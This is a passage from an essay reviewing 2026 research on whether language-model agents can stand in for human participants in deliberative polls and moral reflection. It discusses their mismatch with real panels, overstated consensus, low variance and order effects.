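In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used language models to rerun a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from real respondents' records of age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six for three rounds. Among real participants who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after the information stage and 59.2% at the end. Across six language models, the agents' support ranged from 29% to 89% at the start and from 31% to 49% after the debate, so every simulation ended with a majority for halting construction.

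The debate itself seems to have contributed little to this. When Jang and colleagues let each agent see only its own earlier remarks, the final figures differed from those of the debate by at most 9 points. The comparison with the real event is not quite fair, because that event lasted three days and had experts and moderators. But those differences can't explain why five of the six models were already significantly off before the agents had read anything.

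In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave simulated participants balanced briefings and compared their changes of opinion with those of the 526 real participants in America in One Room. On questions about the opposing party, scored from 0 to 10, the real participants became 0.21 points less hostile, while GPT-5.1's simulated participants became 0.50 points more hostile. Three other models' participants became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real ones, and a fifth model's hardly changed.

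The real participants discussed the issues as well as reading about them, which may explain part of the mismatch, although Wali and Tayyab report consistent results when they added responses from simulated peers. Their control condition is more worrying, because hostility fell by 0.75 points in both models they tested when they replaced the briefings with articles on pasta, gardening and chess. A simulation can therefore produce a change that looks like the result of reflection even when the reading is unrelated to the question.

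Groups of language-model agents may also agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used agents to replay the discussions of 100 human groups working on a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over. Each agent began with a real participant's answer. Among the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups using a model's chat mode and 95.6% using its reasoning mode.

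Simulations also tend to understate how much people vary. In the housing study, Qwen 2.5 14B was the model closest to humans on the main measure, but the median variance in its answers was about a tenth of the human variance. In Kang's test, a small model's answers were almost completely predictable for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. This is a serious defect even in a simulation that gets the average right, because the procedure for the hospital depends on measuring spread.

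### Order effects in the models themselves

Language models also show order effects. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether such presentation effects are larger in models than in humans. In the housing study, Cai and colleagues measured how much more owners than renters turned against a housing project when it moved closer to their homes. On a four-point scale, the difference was 0.285 points among 843 real respondents and 0.242 for Qwen. But Qwen's figure shifted by 0.367 depending on whether it considered the near or the distant project first, which is more than the effect itself. The human figure shifted by 0.036, which could be chance. Cai and colleagues didn't test the two shifts against each other, so they don't claim that the model was more sensitive to order.

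*Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a standard statistical method. When the same observations came in different orders, the model could end with different estimates, whereas the statistical method ended in the same state each time. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), two models completed fewer tasks when they saw an ambiguous version before the clarification than when the clarification came first, although they had equivalent information by the end. These were estimation and practical tasks, not moral questions, but they show that the order in which a model receives information can change its results even when the information is equivalent.

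A model may also fail to fully reconsider an earlier step. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tested eight models in conversations where a user replaced one piece of information with another. At first, all eight relied more on the new information. Four turns later, four showed no clear preference and the other four relied more on the original mention of the old information. So a simulated Maria who is asked to reconsider Monday's argument may still be influenced by it. Researchers can remedy this by deleting Monday from the record and starting again, which they can't do with a real person.

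Choosing the most accurate model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence at four different positions in a series of ten. The model with the best forecast scores also had the largest order effect. Letting models write out their reasoning changed this effect by only the equivalent of about 12% in the odds.

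Longer simulations bring further changes. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions. In a related test of one-sided persuasion, stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, but the models' choices of action kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A researcher who recorded only the stated beliefs would have concluded too soon that the models had stopped changing.

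### What agreement among simulations would show

Suppose a thousand simulated Marias hear the arguments about age in different orders and all conclude that age should count. This would show that order did not affect that conclusion for that model with those instructions. It would be weak evidence about the real Maria, because the simulations all run on the same model and may just be converging on the answer that model tends to give.

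Jang and colleagues found something very similar on other policy questions. They started some groups of simulated agents with everyone on one side, some with everyone on the other, and some evenly divided. On six of seven questions, the groups ended close together wherever they had started, which looks like convergence between persons. On five of the seven, however, the real population's opinion lay outside the range where the groups ended. That alone wouldn't refute the simulation, since the population hadn't deliberated and might have changed its opinion if it had. But in the nuclear poll, where a real panel had deliberated, the simulations also failed to match the panel's final opinion. Much of the agents' movement also disappeared when a line in the instructions reminded them of their starting position, so the apparent convergence depended partly on leaving that line out.

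Agreement also wouldn't show that the answer was right. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) presents a version of reflective equilibrium for language models and associates it with greater accuracy and truthfulness, but Shao's results are a reason not to rely on agreement alone. When he replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of groups in reasoning mode still agreed, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. On the original puzzle, agents in this mode reached full agreement in 91.0% of groups even when they couldn't see one another's messages. Their agreement was therefore much less informative than agreement among people who had thought separately. On a moral question, we would also have no answer key to check the agreed answer against.

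Agreement would deserve more weight if it survived changes of model, instructions and starting position, and if irrelevant reading didn't produce it. The simulation should also predict something about real people that its designers didn't already know. For example, they could fit it to the first three sessions of the hospital's study and have it predict the gap and the number of individual switches in the fourth. Success would give them much more reason to trust it for a fifth session than for a thousandth. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) tested nine current models with a set of quality checks for simulated opinions in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, and none passed the full assessment.

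Models may be more useful for helping people reflect than for replacing them. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to bring out arguments for people to consider, though they had no benchmark for testing how well this works. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 people discussed 65 policy proposals with six language models, and their changes of opinion were positively associated with those in four deliberative polls. The hospital could ask a model to write the best case for an endpoint that nobody in a participant's group had reached. It should randomise which model writes the case so that the same model doesn't influence every participant.
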